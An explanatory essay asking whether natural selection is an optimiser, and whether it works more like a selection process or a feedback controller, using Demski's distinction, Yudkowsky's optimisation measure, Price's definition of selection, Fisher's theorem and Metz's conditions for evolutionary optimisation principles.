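# Is natural selection an optimiser or a feedback control process?

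## What separates a selection process from a control process?

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace published the idea in 1858, and Darwin developed it at length the following year in *On the Origin of Species*. In one of Darwin's examples, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so more of them live to breed. Their cubs tend to have long legs too, and the trait becomes more common over generations. The selection pressure arises because any population, even one of elephants, would grow geometrically if nothing checked it, but limited food, predators and disease mean that only some of the animals that could reproduce do.

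Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary geneticist, reduced Darwin's argument to three requirements, which he stated in slightly different forms in 1970 and 1978. Individuals must vary. The variation must be heritable, so that on average offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. Different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. A population that meets these requirements will usually change in make-up, though philosophers have since found odd cases in which it does not. On Darwin's account, a long series of such changes can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

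Darwin modelled the phrase "natural selection" on the work of breeders, who choose which of their dogs or pigeons will mate. In the wild no one makes that choice, and "selection" consists of some animals breeding while others die before they can.

The term also has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "focused", natural selection is only the step at which some variants out-reproduce others, and theorists treat mutation and inheritance separately. Selection in this sense is like a sieve, filtering existing variants without making new ones. In the wide or "capacious" sense, it is the whole cycle of variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. The argument over whether natural selection optimises concerns this whole cycle, repeated over many generations.

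### Optimisation as hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) and his related essays on artificial intelligence use "optimisation" in a particular sense, for any process that reliably reaches a small, high-ranked part of a large space of possibilities. His example, in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, is a car. If its parts or atoms were shuffled at random, the result would almost certainly not travel anywhere. A car is therefore a very improbable arrangement for someone who wants to travel, and an optimisation process can produce such arrangements. Yudkowsky counted human intelligence as one optimisation process and natural selection as another, with efficient replicators as its target.

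He gave the idea a number in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and some way of saying how large a set of outcomes is, which for a finite set can be plain counting. Take the outcome that the process actually reached. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high and call that number n. Call the number of all possible outcomes N. The fraction n/N is then the chance that a blind draw would do as well as the process did, and the power of the process in bits is

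log₂(N/n).

A stretch of DNA ten letters long has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, because each position can hold any of four letters. If a biologist could rank them all, without ties, by how well a bacterium carrying each one reproduces, a process that ended on the single best sequence would score 20 bits. A process that ended on the 1,024th best would score 10. The score rises by one bit each time the share of sequences that rank at least as high as the result is halved.

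The arithmetic is easy, but both inputs cause problems. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that nobody has specified which distribution "a million random tries" should be drawn from. The later review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* addresses this by assuming a default distribution, representing what one would expect if nobody acted or if the agent took some default action. For organisms, the choice of baseline greatly affects the score. Almost no random string of DNA would build a living thing, so every living creature scores very high against random strings, but the same creature may score close to zero against random mutants of its own parents.

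The ranking is no simpler, because an observer has to read a preference into the results of natural selection, whereas a car buyer can state one. Yudkowsky conceded that neither evolution nor human beings have a consistent utility function (a rule that assigns every outcome a fixed value), so he offered "optimization process" as an approximate label for both.

The measure also doesn't account for how a process reached its result, and this is the gap that matters most here. Two processes could each score 20 bits, one by trying half a million sequences and keeping the best, the other by building a single sequence and correcting it letter by letter.

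### Demski's two prototypes

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed splitting optimisation into two clusters, selection and control, because he thought people were using one word for two different things. He said he had no formal statement of the distinction and explained it through examples, chiefly a search algorithm and a missile.

The search algorithm is simulated annealing, a standard method for finding good solutions to problems with too many possible solutions to check. The program constructs a candidate, which might be a setting of all the numerical weights in a neural network, and receives a score for it. Then it tries another, usually a slightly altered version of the current one, and keeps it if it scores higher. Early in the run, the program also accepts some lower-scoring candidates so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent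 solution, but it accepts fewer of them as the run goes on. After many rounds, it returns one candidate. Testing the thousands of bad candidates along the way uses computing time but has no other consequence.

A heat-seeking missile uses sensors to detect where the heat is and actuators to turn itself. It flies only once, so it cannot miss and try again. During the flight it has only partial information, but this is often good enough to steer by. Each turn moves the missile closer to the target or further away, and also changes which later turns are useful. If the missile swings too far one way, it may no longer be able to turn back towards the target.

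A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, contrasts the missile with a device that can teleport its owner to any point in space and back. The owner can find the target by visiting places and comparing them, which the missile cannot do because it has no way back.

From these examples Demski drew four marks of a selection process:

1. It can instantiate any option in the search space, that is, produce it and try it, though it may run out of time before it has tried them all.
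2. It gets direct feedback on the quality of each option it tries, even if each evaluation is expensive.
3. The quality of an option does not depend on what the process chose earlier.
4. Only the final output matters.

The missile meets none of these criteria for selection. It flies only one of its possible paths, and the full result is available only for that path, too late for the missile to use. Its earlier turns affect how good the later ones are. It also produces nothing separate from the flight, which itself succeeds or fails.

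Optimisation is also easier to measure in bits for selection than for control. For simulated annealing, someone has written down the space of options and the scoring rule, so anyone can compare the program's answer with a random draw. Demski called this a fairly objective situation. For the missile, the measure would have to count flights that never took place. It is also unclear what an unguided flight would be, since the fins could be locked straight or move at random. The missile need not contain an explicit statement of its goal either, so an observer may have to infer one. Demski still regarded selection and control as meaningful notions and wanted to keep the word "optimisation" for both.

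A thermostat is a simpler control process than a missile. It works by negative feedback, switching the heating on or off to bring the room back towards a chosen temperature, called the set point. Demski described plants as very complex thermostats with no target written down inside them. He put bottle caps at the bottom of the scale because they do one job well without sensing or moving anything.

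Either kind of process can also contain the other. A chess program plays each game once, and every move affects the result, so in relation to its opponent it is a controller. Between moves, it performs selection by examining and comparing many possible continuations. The same system can therefore be both a selector and a controller, depending on which part of its work one considers.

Demski wrote in the post that as evaluating options takes more and more resources, a search turns into pure control, because when testing is no longer practical, one has to produce a single option and try to make it a good one. One commenter, who evidently knew control engineering, thought this was backwards and replied that people search when they *cannot* do control theory. To heat a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit, one could try out many patterns of switching the heater on and off, but none will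 beat leaving it on while the water is too cold. Demski answered that both things happen. The exchange brings out a difference that the four marks leave implicit. A controller only works if it already has some reliable link built into it between what it senses and which way it should push, whereas a selection process can do without that link if it can tolerate mistakes.

The marks also don't amount to a definition. Demski tried using the quality of feedback as the dividing line but abandoned it. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, relies on noisy estimates, yet he still considered it solidly a selection process, and a thermostat with a flawless thermometer would still be a controller. So a process can lack one of the marks and still belong to the selection cluster. Anyone who wants to exclude natural selection from that cluster has to show that it lacks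 several marks, or one that matters more than the others.

### "Obviously a selection process"

Demski wrote the post in response to a paper on learned optimisation in AI, where training produces a system that itself optimises. Under the paper's definition, a system is an optimiser only if it internally searches a space of options for those that score high on an objective function represented within the system. This excludes both thermostats and bottle caps.

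Demski's post mentions natural selection mostly in passing. He first cites it to explain why he chose the word "selection". The simplest selection process is a filter, which lets some items through and stops others. A filter used once cannot achieve much, but natural selection is far more powerful because the filtering repeats. He later raises natural selection as a problem for a definition he is considering, which he thinks is the best so far. Under this definition, selection is offline optimisation, where only the final result counts, and control is online optimisation, where every trial counts as a real outcome. Evolution by natural selection, he writes, is "obviously a selection process according to the distinction as I make it", yet it looks much more like an online algorithm than an offline one.

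He concluded that the definition was missing something. But if the best available test classifies natural selection as a control process, perhaps it is one, and the word to give up is "obviously". He offered no argument for that word at that point in the post.

Two readers challenged him on this in the comments. Reader A in the table below listed features of evolution that seemed to belong to control. Reader B checked natural selection against each of the four marks in order, then asked why it had seemed an obvious example when it fit them so poorly.

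| Test | Commenter A | Commenter B |
|---|---|---|
| Can it instantiate any option? | No. Most of the search space is unreachable. | No. It can only make local changes to what already exists, though Demski had already dealt with local search. |
| Does it get direct feedback? | The feedback is far from perfect. | Yes. |
| Is an option's quality independent of earlier choices? | Previous outputs heavily constrain each step of evaluation, and there is no going back. | No. Earlier choices usually make up an important part of the environment. |
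| Does only the final output matter? | There is no final output distinct from the process itself. | Apparently not. What matters is the quality of the current output. |
| Is it online? | Strictly so. | Yes. |

A also observed that evolution works directly on the world without a map of it, whereas a chess program, for example, compares moves on a model of the board before making one. However, A conceded that evolution is massively parallel, so many different options are tried at each step and only some survive, which is clearly selection in Demski's sense. A added that evolution is such an inefficient optimiser, whichever type it is, that nobody should be surprised if it lacks many of the typical features of its class.

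B's point about local changes is weak as it stands, and B more or less says so. Demski had argued that local search, in which each new option is a small change to one already tried, leaves every option available in principle and only shortens the list under consideration at any moment. Simulated annealing, his own model of a selection process, also usually works by small changes. A's version is harder to answer. If small steps cannot lead to most of the space at all, which is a question for biology, then natural selection fails the first mark in a way that a well-designed annealing program does not.

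On the third test, both commenters refer to earlier steps but mean different things. B means that a trait's value depends on what else is alive. Long legs are worth more to a wolf when its prey is already fast, and the prey may have become fast because of earlier wolves. A's complaint is more about which options a lineage can still try from where it is now. Demski's third test strictly covers only B's point, but his description of control mentioned that earlier choices can change both how good later choices are and which ones are available. A population might show either kind of dependence without the other, so each needs separate evidence.

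The two critics also differ on feedback, which A calls far from perfect and B grants is direct. These claims do not quite contradict each other. Feedback is direct when the option itself is scored in the setting that counts, and natural selection does very well here because what it "scores" is the organism's own survival and reproduction. Natural selection looks much worse if feedback must also be perfect, meaning that the score contains no error. The fastest wolf can be killed by a falling rock before it breeds. The ambiguity comes from Demski's post, which lists this mark as direct feedback but later discusses it under the heading of perfect feedback. How much the noise matters depends on its size relative to the real differences between variants, and on how many individuals share the variant being tested.

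Both commenters assumed that natural selection is an optimiser and argued only about which kind. Whether it optimises at all is a separate question. In Demski's scheme, selection and control are both forms of optimisation, and optimisation needs a ranking of outcomes. If there is no stable ranking that populations tend to move up, then natural selection is neither a selection process nor a control process in his sense, even if it filters a lot of variation. Yudkowsky's remark about approximation shows that this possibility is not far-fetched.

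The second question, which the checklist addresses, is whether natural selection reaches its high-ranked outcomes by comparing many options or by steering along one path. It arises only if the answer to the first question is yes, at least roughly or under some conditions. Demski himself allowed that "selection" and "control" might be different ways of analysing a process instead of different kinds of process. We would still need the answers to the separate tests, because the reach of mutation and the noise in reproduction are the same under either description.

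## What is the case for calling natural selection a selection process?

Demski's missile makes only one flight, so an engineer has to imagine how its other possible flights would have gone. The wolves in a population have legs of different lengths and hunt through the same winter, so a biologist can compare long-legged and short-legged wolves by counting the cubs they raise.

In this respect natural selection is even further from the missile than simulated annealing is. An annealing program usually holds one candidate and tries one alteration at a time, whereas every litter in a population is a batch of new trials. If the core of Demski's idea is that a selection process produces options and compares them, natural selection is a better example than simulated annealing, which he chose.

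### Price's definition

One could object that this stretches the word. In ordinary speech, to select is to pick some things out of a collection, and a wolf cub was never in the collection of adult wolves. Wallace pointed out in an 1866 letter to Darwin that Darwin was using the word in a new sense. In *The Nature of Selection*, written in about 1971 and published posthumously, the population geneticist George Price (1995) looked for a definition that would cover both the ordinary sense and Darwin's.

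His working example is a row of flasks, each holding a solution of a different strength. Somebody pours some liquid from each flask into its own beaker. If they pour a lot from the strong solutions and a little from the weak ones, the average strength across all the beakers will be higher than it was across the flasks, although no single solution has changed. Price called the fraction that passes from flask to beaker the selection coefficient,

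sᵢ = w′ᵢ/wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the amount in flask i beforehand and w′ᵢ the amount in its beaker afterwards. Selection on a property, here strength, occurs when the amounts that come through have a non-random relation to that property. (The Price equation expresses this relation as a covariance.)

Picking seven apples out of twelve fits the scheme if each rejected apple counts as an empty package with a coefficient of 0. Reproduction also fits, but the coefficient can exceed 1 and the second set can contain copies. Price gave the example of six domestic fowl that carry twelve copies of a gene between them, seven of them of type G. The birds with fewer copies of G tend to conceive more chicks. Among the nine chicks, G makes up 9 of the 18 copies, so its frequency has dropped from 0.58 to 0.50. Two chicks that carry three copies of G between them then die before hatching, which lowers the frequency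 to 0.43.

Only the second drop involves any deaths. *The textbook—and misguided—presentation of natural selection* (2016), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, makes the same point with lizards. If every hatchling survives to breed, but those that digest their food better leave more young, the genes for good digestion will spread. Nothing weeds out the other lizards, at least until there are so many lizards that food runs short. The image of a sieve therefore fits only some cases of natural selection.

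Price's definition of selection covers both natural selection and picking apples, and he deliberately left preferences and decisions out of it. But his definition is broader than Demski's. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) applies Price's idea to business firms as well as animals, and describes a wolverine that kills the slowest reindeer in a herd, which raises the herd's average speed. If the wolverine killed the fastest reindeer instead, the average would fall, and this would still be selection. A process can therefore select in Price's sense indefinitely without optimising anything.

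The definition is also loose about what the first set may contain. Price counted the choice of one symbol from an alphabet as selection, although the sender of a message never produces the other symbols. If possibilities can fill the first set, then a missile that takes one of many possible headings is also selecting. The fowl example differs from the missile in that all six birds existed, which Price's definition doesn't require.

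### Why repetition matters

A single round of filtering can't achieve much, as Demski said, and many rounds of filtering the same collection aren't much better, because each round uses up some of the differences it works on. Hodgson and Knudsen note that repeated selection from a fixed set has to stop when one member or none is left. Copying removes this limit because copies are imperfect, so every generation brings new differences. They call selection with imperfect copying "generative selection", and it can in principle go on indefinitely. According to Price, new variation lets strong selection build up complexity quickly, but when selection is weak, the same random changes break down what earlier selection built.

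The philosopher Karen Neander used a stack of sieves to illustrate repeated selection without new variation. Gravel poured in at the top passes through finer and finer meshes, and only the smallest grains reach the bottom. The last sieve alone would have let through the same grains, even though each sieve seems to build on the work of the one above.

Richard Dawkins gave the best-known demonstration of the alternative in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). His target was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including the spaces. The 26 letters and a space can form 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, strings of that length. A computer that tried a billion random strings every second would need nearly 4 × 10²³ years on average to find the target. Dawkins's program instead makes many copies of a random string, with occasional errors, then does the same with whichever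 copy is closest to the target.

To calculate how much this helps, Rudy Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, simplifies the program to a combination lock. In each round every wheel that shows a wrong letter spins at random, and every wheel that shows the right letter stays where it is. When d wheels are still wrong, the next correct letter takes about 27/d rounds to turn up. Starting with all 28 wrong, the lock needs roughly

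27 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28) ≈ 106 rounds.

If the letters can only be matched in order from left to right, Arthur's formula gives 729 rounds, which is slower but still tiny compared with 10⁴⁰.

A bigger population can't replace accumulation. Arthur calculates that a billion searchers, each making a billion random guesses with a 26-letter alphabet, could expect to find a phrase of only about 12 letters, because the length they can reach grows with the logarithm of the number of guesses. This slightly complicates the case made so far, because most of natural selection's power doesn't come from the side-by-side trials that make it look so unlike a missile.

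The phrase example has a well-known flaw because the program is given its target in advance. It rewards strings for resembling the target phrase, whereas natural selection doesn't favour a wolf for resembling its distant descendants. Arthur replies that the target is a device for reasoning backwards. It lets us ask how long random variation would take to produce an eye from a light-sensitive patch, without claiming that evolution aims at one. That is a fair use of the model, but it assumes that every step is advantageous when it occurs. Arthur shows how much depends on this assumption with the puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time. If any string is allowed, four changes are enough. If every step must be an English word, his route goes through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, and for other pairs of words there may be no route at all.

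The fixed target also makes the example fit Demski's marks too easily. It guarantees that a string's score doesn't depend on which strings came before it, and it gives the run a final string that counts as its output. The weasel program is clearly a selection process, and it shows how repeated selection can be so powerful, but we can't use it to determine whether evolution in the wild has those two features.

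### Does selection create anything?

Neander argued in papers of 1988 and 1995 that cumulative selection affects which variants appear later, because each new mutation arises in organisms that already carry the earlier successful variants. She was answering an old objection to Darwin, that selection only keeps or discards what mutation supplies. If that were all selection did, calling it an optimiser would credit it with work done by mutation.

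*Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* restates her argument for a simple species in which each organism has one parent and a single copy of each gene. The whole species starts with the genes A1, B1 and C1. A mutation turns A1 into A2, and selection spreads A2 until every member has it. B2 and C2 then arise and spread in the same way.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of these mutations occurs in one birth in a million, and that there are a million births per generation. The chance that a newborn acquires all three at once is one in 10¹⁸, so this would happen about once in a trillion generations. Once A2 and B2 have spread to everyone, however, each newborn needs only C2, which will occur about once a generation. Selection makes the full set more likely by spreading the first two mutations through the population, without changing the mutation rate.

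A2 begins in a single organism, and without selection it would most likely die out with that organism's line. It might spread by genetic drift, and Arthur grants that changes with no advantage can accumulate too. But drift spreads useless changes as readily as useful ones, so it doesn't account for a run of improvements. Neander's reply is therefore sound, provided that the intermediate forms do better than their rivals. Selection greatly changes which combinations of mutations are likely to appear, even though it doesn't make the mutations themselves.

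The philosopher Elliott Sober, her main opponent, accepted that cumulative selection is how complex adaptations arise. According to *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013), Sober denied only that selection can explain why an individual organism has the traits it does instead of "the very same individual having different traits". He made this argument in a 1984 book also titled *The Nature of Selection*.

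In a 1995 reply to Neander, Sober argued that selection can explain why an organism exists without explaining why it has the traits it has. Birch (2012) quotes and reconstructs the argument in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*. Sober compared selection to his taste for sweet things, which explains why a waiter brings him a dessert but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream. He also imagined a small family tree of organisms with one parent each, in which selection favours trait G over trait B. One organism with G has two offspring, and one with B has none. If selection had favoured B instead, those two offspring would either never have been born or would still have inherited G from their parent. No change in selection alone would have given them B.

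This relies on Sober's test for what counts as an explanation. Selection helps to explain why an organism has G rather than B only if reversing the selection would have given that organism B. Birch argues that the test is too strict, using the example of a failed trip from London to Paris. Leaves on the line have blocked the trains in London, and the drivers in Paris are on strike. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would have got the traveller to Paris on its own, so by Sober's test neither the leaves nor the strike helps to explain why the traveller is still in London.

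Birch then applies the test to a dark moth whose parents were both dark. Suppose selection against pale moths is so severe that pale parents would have died before breeding. If this moth's parents had carried the pale gene, the moth would not have existed, so it would not have been pale. The test therefore implies that the parents' genes don't help to explain the moth's colour, which is absurd.

Birch seems right to reject the test, but that doesn't by itself prove that selection explains the traits of individuals. To argue for that, he needs a different account of explanation. We don't need to settle this to answer the question of optimisation. We would judge an optimiser of moths by which kinds of moth the population comes to contain, and Sober and Neander agree that selection both changes the proportions of existing kinds and helps new kinds to arise.

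### A population of one

If accumulation provides most of the power, a population may not be necessary. Arthur's lock has a single row of wheels. It doesn't reproduce or compete with other locks, but it still finds the phrase in about 106 rounds. Arthur concludes that Lewontin's three requirements are a special case of a more general process, which he calls cumulative selection. This process requires something whose features vary at random, some states that last longer than others, and a rate of change low enough for each gain to last until the next one.

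He developed this partly in response to the biologist W. Ford Doolittle, who argued in 2014 that natural selection could act through survival alone. In the simplest version of Doolittle's idea, a collection of things that neither reproduce nor compete shrinks until only the durable ones are left. Arthur thinks this version is no more than Neander's stack of sieves, because nothing new enters it. The idea becomes more interesting if the survivors also change. Doolittle had in mind something like clades, each made up of an ancestral species and all its descendants. A clade gains and loses species over time, and one with many species is less likely to disappear than one with few. On Arthur's account, cumulative selection can therefore act on the diversity of a single clade, without a population of clades.

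His most concrete example is Pando, an aspen grove of about 40 hectares whose trees are all stems growing from one root system. New stems come up within 30 or 40 metres of old ones and die sooner where the soil is poor or grazing is heavy, so the shape and density of the grove gradually come to suit the ground. If new stems could appear anywhere, good patches would fill up only by luck and the gains would not accumulate.

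Pando is one organism, but it has many stems in different places at the same time, and some last longer than others. If we count stems instead of groves, we can make the usual side-by-side comparison, so Pando isn't a very hard case. Arthur comes close to conceding this when he says that almost the same argument would apply to any asexual species, since its members are all clones of a common ancestor.

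The lock is harder to explain away, but its correct letters never slip, an advantage a living thing would lack. Arthur also considers a lock whose correct letters can slip. By his formula, a single row of 28 wheels loses letters too fast to finish the phrase if each correct letter changes more than about once in 700 rounds. A population can tolerate far more mistakes. If each letter has a 5 per cent chance of being miscopied, a string with 27 correct letters will pass all of them on to about a quarter of its copies. A hundred copies would therefore include around 25 intact ones from which to continue, whereas a single copy would probably lose at least one correct letter.

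This gives the population a role that the calculation about a billion guessers missed, which is to keep the old version alive while new ones are being tested. A harmful mutation in one wolf removes at most that wolf from the species, whereas a fatal change to the only member of a population ends the process. Arthur's conditions include the unstated assumption that this doesn't happen. A population of one is like the missile in having nothing to fall back on if a change goes badly.

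One difference from the missile can remain. In the lock, chance picks every new letter and feedback only affects whether the letter stays, whereas feedback from the missile's sensors determines which way it turns. A single lineage that changed blindly and kept what lasted would still resemble selection in this respect, even with nothing to compare it to.

But Arthur's category doesn't preserve that difference. He counts stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection, although each step follows a calculated slope and the randomness comes only from the choice of training data. He also includes DaisyWorld, a model planet on which black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings while white ones reflect it and cool them. When the planet is too hot, the white daisies do better and bring the temperature down. Arthur describes the planet's reflectivity as a cumulatively selected feature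 because states that keep the temperature tolerable last longer. He also calls the process "rein control" because the two kinds of daisy pull the temperature in opposite directions. He admits that his recipe may fit too many processes. It fits some that Demski would call controllers, so even if a population of one meets Arthur's conditions, it may not be a selection process in Demski's sense.

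## Does natural selection maximise anything?

Wild populations have no target phrase like the one in Dawkins's program, so if they tend to move up a ranking of outcomes, the ranking must be based on something else. The obvious candidate is fitness, the expected reproductive output of a type in a given environment. "Survival of the fittest" sounds like a claim that fitness increases.

### Constant fitness and no sex

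In the simplest case it does go up. Take asexual organisms whose offspring are exact copies of them, and suppose that each type has a fixed fitness w. If a type makes up a fraction p of this generation, its share of the next is

p′ = pw/W,

where W is the mean fitness of the population. Types with above-average fitness become more common and the others become rarer. To find the new mean, multiply each type's new share by its fitness and add up the results. The sum is the average of w² divided by W, so the mean changes by

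ΔW = (average of w² − W²)/W = Var(w)/W.

Var(w), the variance, measures how widely fitness is spread around the mean. Variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it keeps rising as long as some types are fitter than others.

Suppose that half the population has a fitness of 1.0 and half has a fitness of 1.1. The mean is 1.05 and the variance is 0.05², or 0.0025. The mean therefore rises by 0.0025/1.05, or about 0.0024, in one generation, to roughly 1.0524. The ratio of the fitter type to the other grows by 10 per cent every generation, so after 49 generations the fitter type makes up just over 99 per cent of the population and the mean is almost 1.1. The mean then almost stops rising because there is hardly any variance left. Selection has favoured the fittest type present in the population, which may be much less fit than the best type possible.

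This process is also a form of gradient ascent, which means always moving in the direction in which a score rises fastest, as Otwinowski and LaMont (2019) explain in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*. Which direction is steepest depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the plain difference in frequencies, a population moves exactly as far when a type goes from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent as when one goes from 50 to 50.1 per cent, although the first type has doubled its share. The Fisher information metric, a measure from statistics, counts a change as larger when the type is rarer. With two types, a tiny change at 0.1 per cent counts as about 16 times as far as the same change at 50 per cent. The steepest uphill direction under this metric is called the natural gradient. Selection moves the population in this direction, changing each type's frequency in proportion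 to p(w − W).

The natural gradient arises because existing types reproduce at different rates, without anything in the population calculating a slope. A population without variation therefore stays where it is, however steep the landscape. If wolves vary a lot in leg length but hardly at all in coat thickness, equally strong selection will change leg length faster. Otwinowski and LaMont also find that when traits follow a bell curve, prolonged selection resembles a step of Newton's method, which uses a landscape's curvature as well as its slope to jump towards a peak. The resemblance lasts only while enough variation remains.

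So natural selection is an optimiser here in a fairly strong sense, with mean fitness as its objective function. But Otwinowski and LaMont assume that fitness doesn't depend on time or on the frequencies of the types, that offspring are copies of their parents, and that there is no mutation or genetic drift. Even without mutation or drift, selection may not maximise mean fitness if the other assumptions are relaxed.

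### Fisher's theorem

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher announced a similar result for sexual organisms in 1930. He called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. According to the theorem, the rate at which a population's mean fitness increases equals its *additive* genetic variance in fitness. Birch reviews the theorem's history and mathematics in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*.

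The word "additive" is there because sexual parents don't copy themselves. They pass on half their genes, in new combinations, so their offspring inherit only part of whatever made them fit. Fisher isolated that part by giving each version of a gene (each allele) an average effect, written β. For one gene with two alleles, the fitness of an individual carrying alleles i and j is

Wᵢⱼ = βᵢ + βⱼ + ε,

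and the βs are the numbers that make the squares of the leftover errors, ε, as small as possible across the whole population. The additive variance is the variance in βᵢ + βⱼ.

Average effects can change even when the fitness of every genotype stays the same. The sickle-cell allele is the standard example. Where malaria is common, people with one copy resist the disease, while people with two copies have severe anaemia. An extra copy therefore helps when the allele is rare, because it nearly always occurs in someone who has no other. Once the allele is common, an extra copy is often a second one, which does great harm.

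Many readers, including Sewall Wright, the geneticist who introduced the picture of populations climbing an adaptive landscape, took Fisher to mean that mean fitness always increases. Fisher objected to this reading, and in 1941 he constructed an example himself in which mean fitness falls. In 1972 George Price proposed an interpretation that makes both statements true. If P is an allele's frequency now and P′ its frequency in the next generation, the total change in mean fitness is

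ΔW = 2 Σ(P′β′ − Pβ).

Price argued that Fisher's theorem concerns only

2 Σ(P′ − P)β,

in which the frequencies change but the average effects keep their old values. Birch, who uses separate generations for simplicity, gives this partial change as the additive variance divided by W, which has the same form as the result for asexual types. The theorem is exactly true on Price's reading. But it no longer tells us whether the population's mean fitness went up.

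### How sex can lower mean fitness

The sickle-cell case shows how large the gap can be. Suppose, for illustration, that people with no copy of the allele have a fitness of 0.9, people with one copy 1.0, and people with two copies 0.2. If everyone in a population has exactly one copy, mean fitness is 1.0. If they mate at random, a quarter of their children will have no copy, half will have one and a quarter will have two, so mean fitness drops to 0.775 in one generation. Selection then raises it to only about 0.91, as the allele settles at a frequency of one in nine. That is the highest mean fitness a randomly mating population can have with these values, but about four in five people are less fit than those with one copy.

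This recovery is typical with a single gene, random mating and constant differences in survival. Birch notes that under those conditions mean fitness reliably increases and stable resting points correspond to its maxima. When two or more genes interact, mean fitness need not increase.

Recombination can lower a population's mean fitness by more than selection raises it. This can happen in organisms that carry one copy of each gene and mix their genes with a partner's. In a simple example, one gene comes as A or a, and another as B or b. The combination AB has a fitness of 1.2 and ab has 1.1, but the mixtures Ab and aB are badly matched and have only 0.9. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1.15. Selection alone would raise this to 1.152, because AB individuals leave slightly more offspring. If the survivors then pair at random and pass on the two genes independently,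 about a quarter of the offspring are mixtures and the mean falls to 1.09, a drop about thirty times as large as the gain from selection.

Mean fitness can also fall for more than one generation. In *On the non-existence of adaptive topographies* (1964), the geneticist P. A. P. Moran described a two-gene model in which each genotype's fitness is again constant, yet mean fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any peak. This is worse than stopping on a low peak when there is a higher one elsewhere. It happens because a gene spreads if its current carriers do better on average than other individuals, regardless of its effect in the combinations in which their offspring will carry it.

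### When fitness depends on who else is there

Sex isn't needed to break the link between selection and rising fitness. Go back to asexual copying and suppose that the population contains cooperators, who make up a fraction p, and defectors. Every individual gains 3p from the cooperators' efforts, but each cooperator pays a cost of 1 for making the effort. Their fitnesses are

cooperators: 1 + 3p
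defectors: 2 + 3p.

Defectors are fitter by 1 at every value of p, so they always increase. The mean is

W = p(1 + 3p) + (1 − p)(2 + 3p) = 2 + 2p.

The population's mean fitness starts near 4, when almost everyone cooperates, and selection alone reduces it to 2 as the cooperators disappear.

Fisher's theorem, in Price's version, holds throughout. When p is 0.9, cooperators have a fitness of 3.7, defectors have 4.7 and the mean is 3.8. One generation of selection reduces p to about 0.876. If the two fitnesses had stayed the same, the mean would have risen by 0.024, exactly as the theorem requires. This rise is Price's partial change. But with fewer cooperators, everyone's fitness drops by about 0.071, so the mean falls to about 3.753. Mean fitness falls in every generation, even though the partial change is always positive.

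In this example, selection made the defectors spread, and their spread caused both the gain and the worsening environment that led to the loss. Birch is therefore right to reject crediting the gain to selection and blaming the loss on the environment.

Frequency dependence also puts natural selection in conflict with Demski's third mark, that the quality of an option should not depend on what the process chose earlier. A defector's fitness is nearly 5 if its ancestors were almost all cooperators and 2 if they were all defectors, so earlier selection has greatly changed the same option's score. But defecting and cooperating still rank in the same order. A search program could work with a scoring rule that lowered every option's score without changing their order, so dependence on earlier choices is a problem for an optimiser only when it reorders the options.

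### When is there anything to maximise?

Mean fitness is therefore the wrong objective function in general. It could never have been quite right anyway, because no population grows without limit, so over the long run its members must on average do little more than replace themselves, however well adapted they are. Perhaps selection maximises something else.

*When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) works out the conditions under which there is a quantity that natural selection maximises. In the paper, fitness is ρ(X, E), the long-run growth rate of a rare type with traits X in an environment E. The environment is everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including the rest of its species. An established population shapes its own environment and has a growth rate of zero there. A mutant can invade if its growth rate in that environment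 is above zero.

An optimisation principle is a function of the traits that evolution maximises under *any* constraint on which traits are possible. Without the requirement that it hold under any constraint, as Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, one could work out where evolution ends up, choose any function with its peak there, and declare that evolution maximises it. Such a function always exists, so finding one is uninformative.

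In a later article with the same title as the 1996 paper, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) put the condition like this. An optimisation principle exists if and only if there are two functions, ψ for traits and φ for environments, such that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)].

A single number has to describe how capable each type is, and another how favourable each environment is. A type grows if the two numbers add up to more than zero. So if one type copes better than another in one of the environments that can arise, it must cope better in all of them.

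Competition for a single food supply satisfies the condition. Suppose one type of grazer needs ten units of grass per hectare to keep its numbers steady. This type eats the grass down to ten units. A mutant that needs only eight will then increase, eat the grass down to eight and starve out the original type. A mutant that needs only six can later replace it in the same way. Here φ is the amount of grass and ψ is minus the amount that a type needs. Selection maximises the ability to live on little grass, and so minimises the amount of grass. Metz and colleagues call this minimisation a "pessimisation" or *Verelendung* principle, from the German for immiseration, and they prove that every model with an optimisation principle has one.

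The condition is easy to violate. Suppose the grazers also suffer from a parasite, and the types that need less grass are more easily infected. Which type does better now depends on how much grass there is and on how common the parasite is, and a single number can't stand for both. Gyllenberg and colleagues list the patterns of invasion that an optimisation principle rules out:

- Each of two types can keep the other out once it is established, so that whichever came first stays.
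- Each of two types increases when it is rare, so that both persist.
- Three types beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

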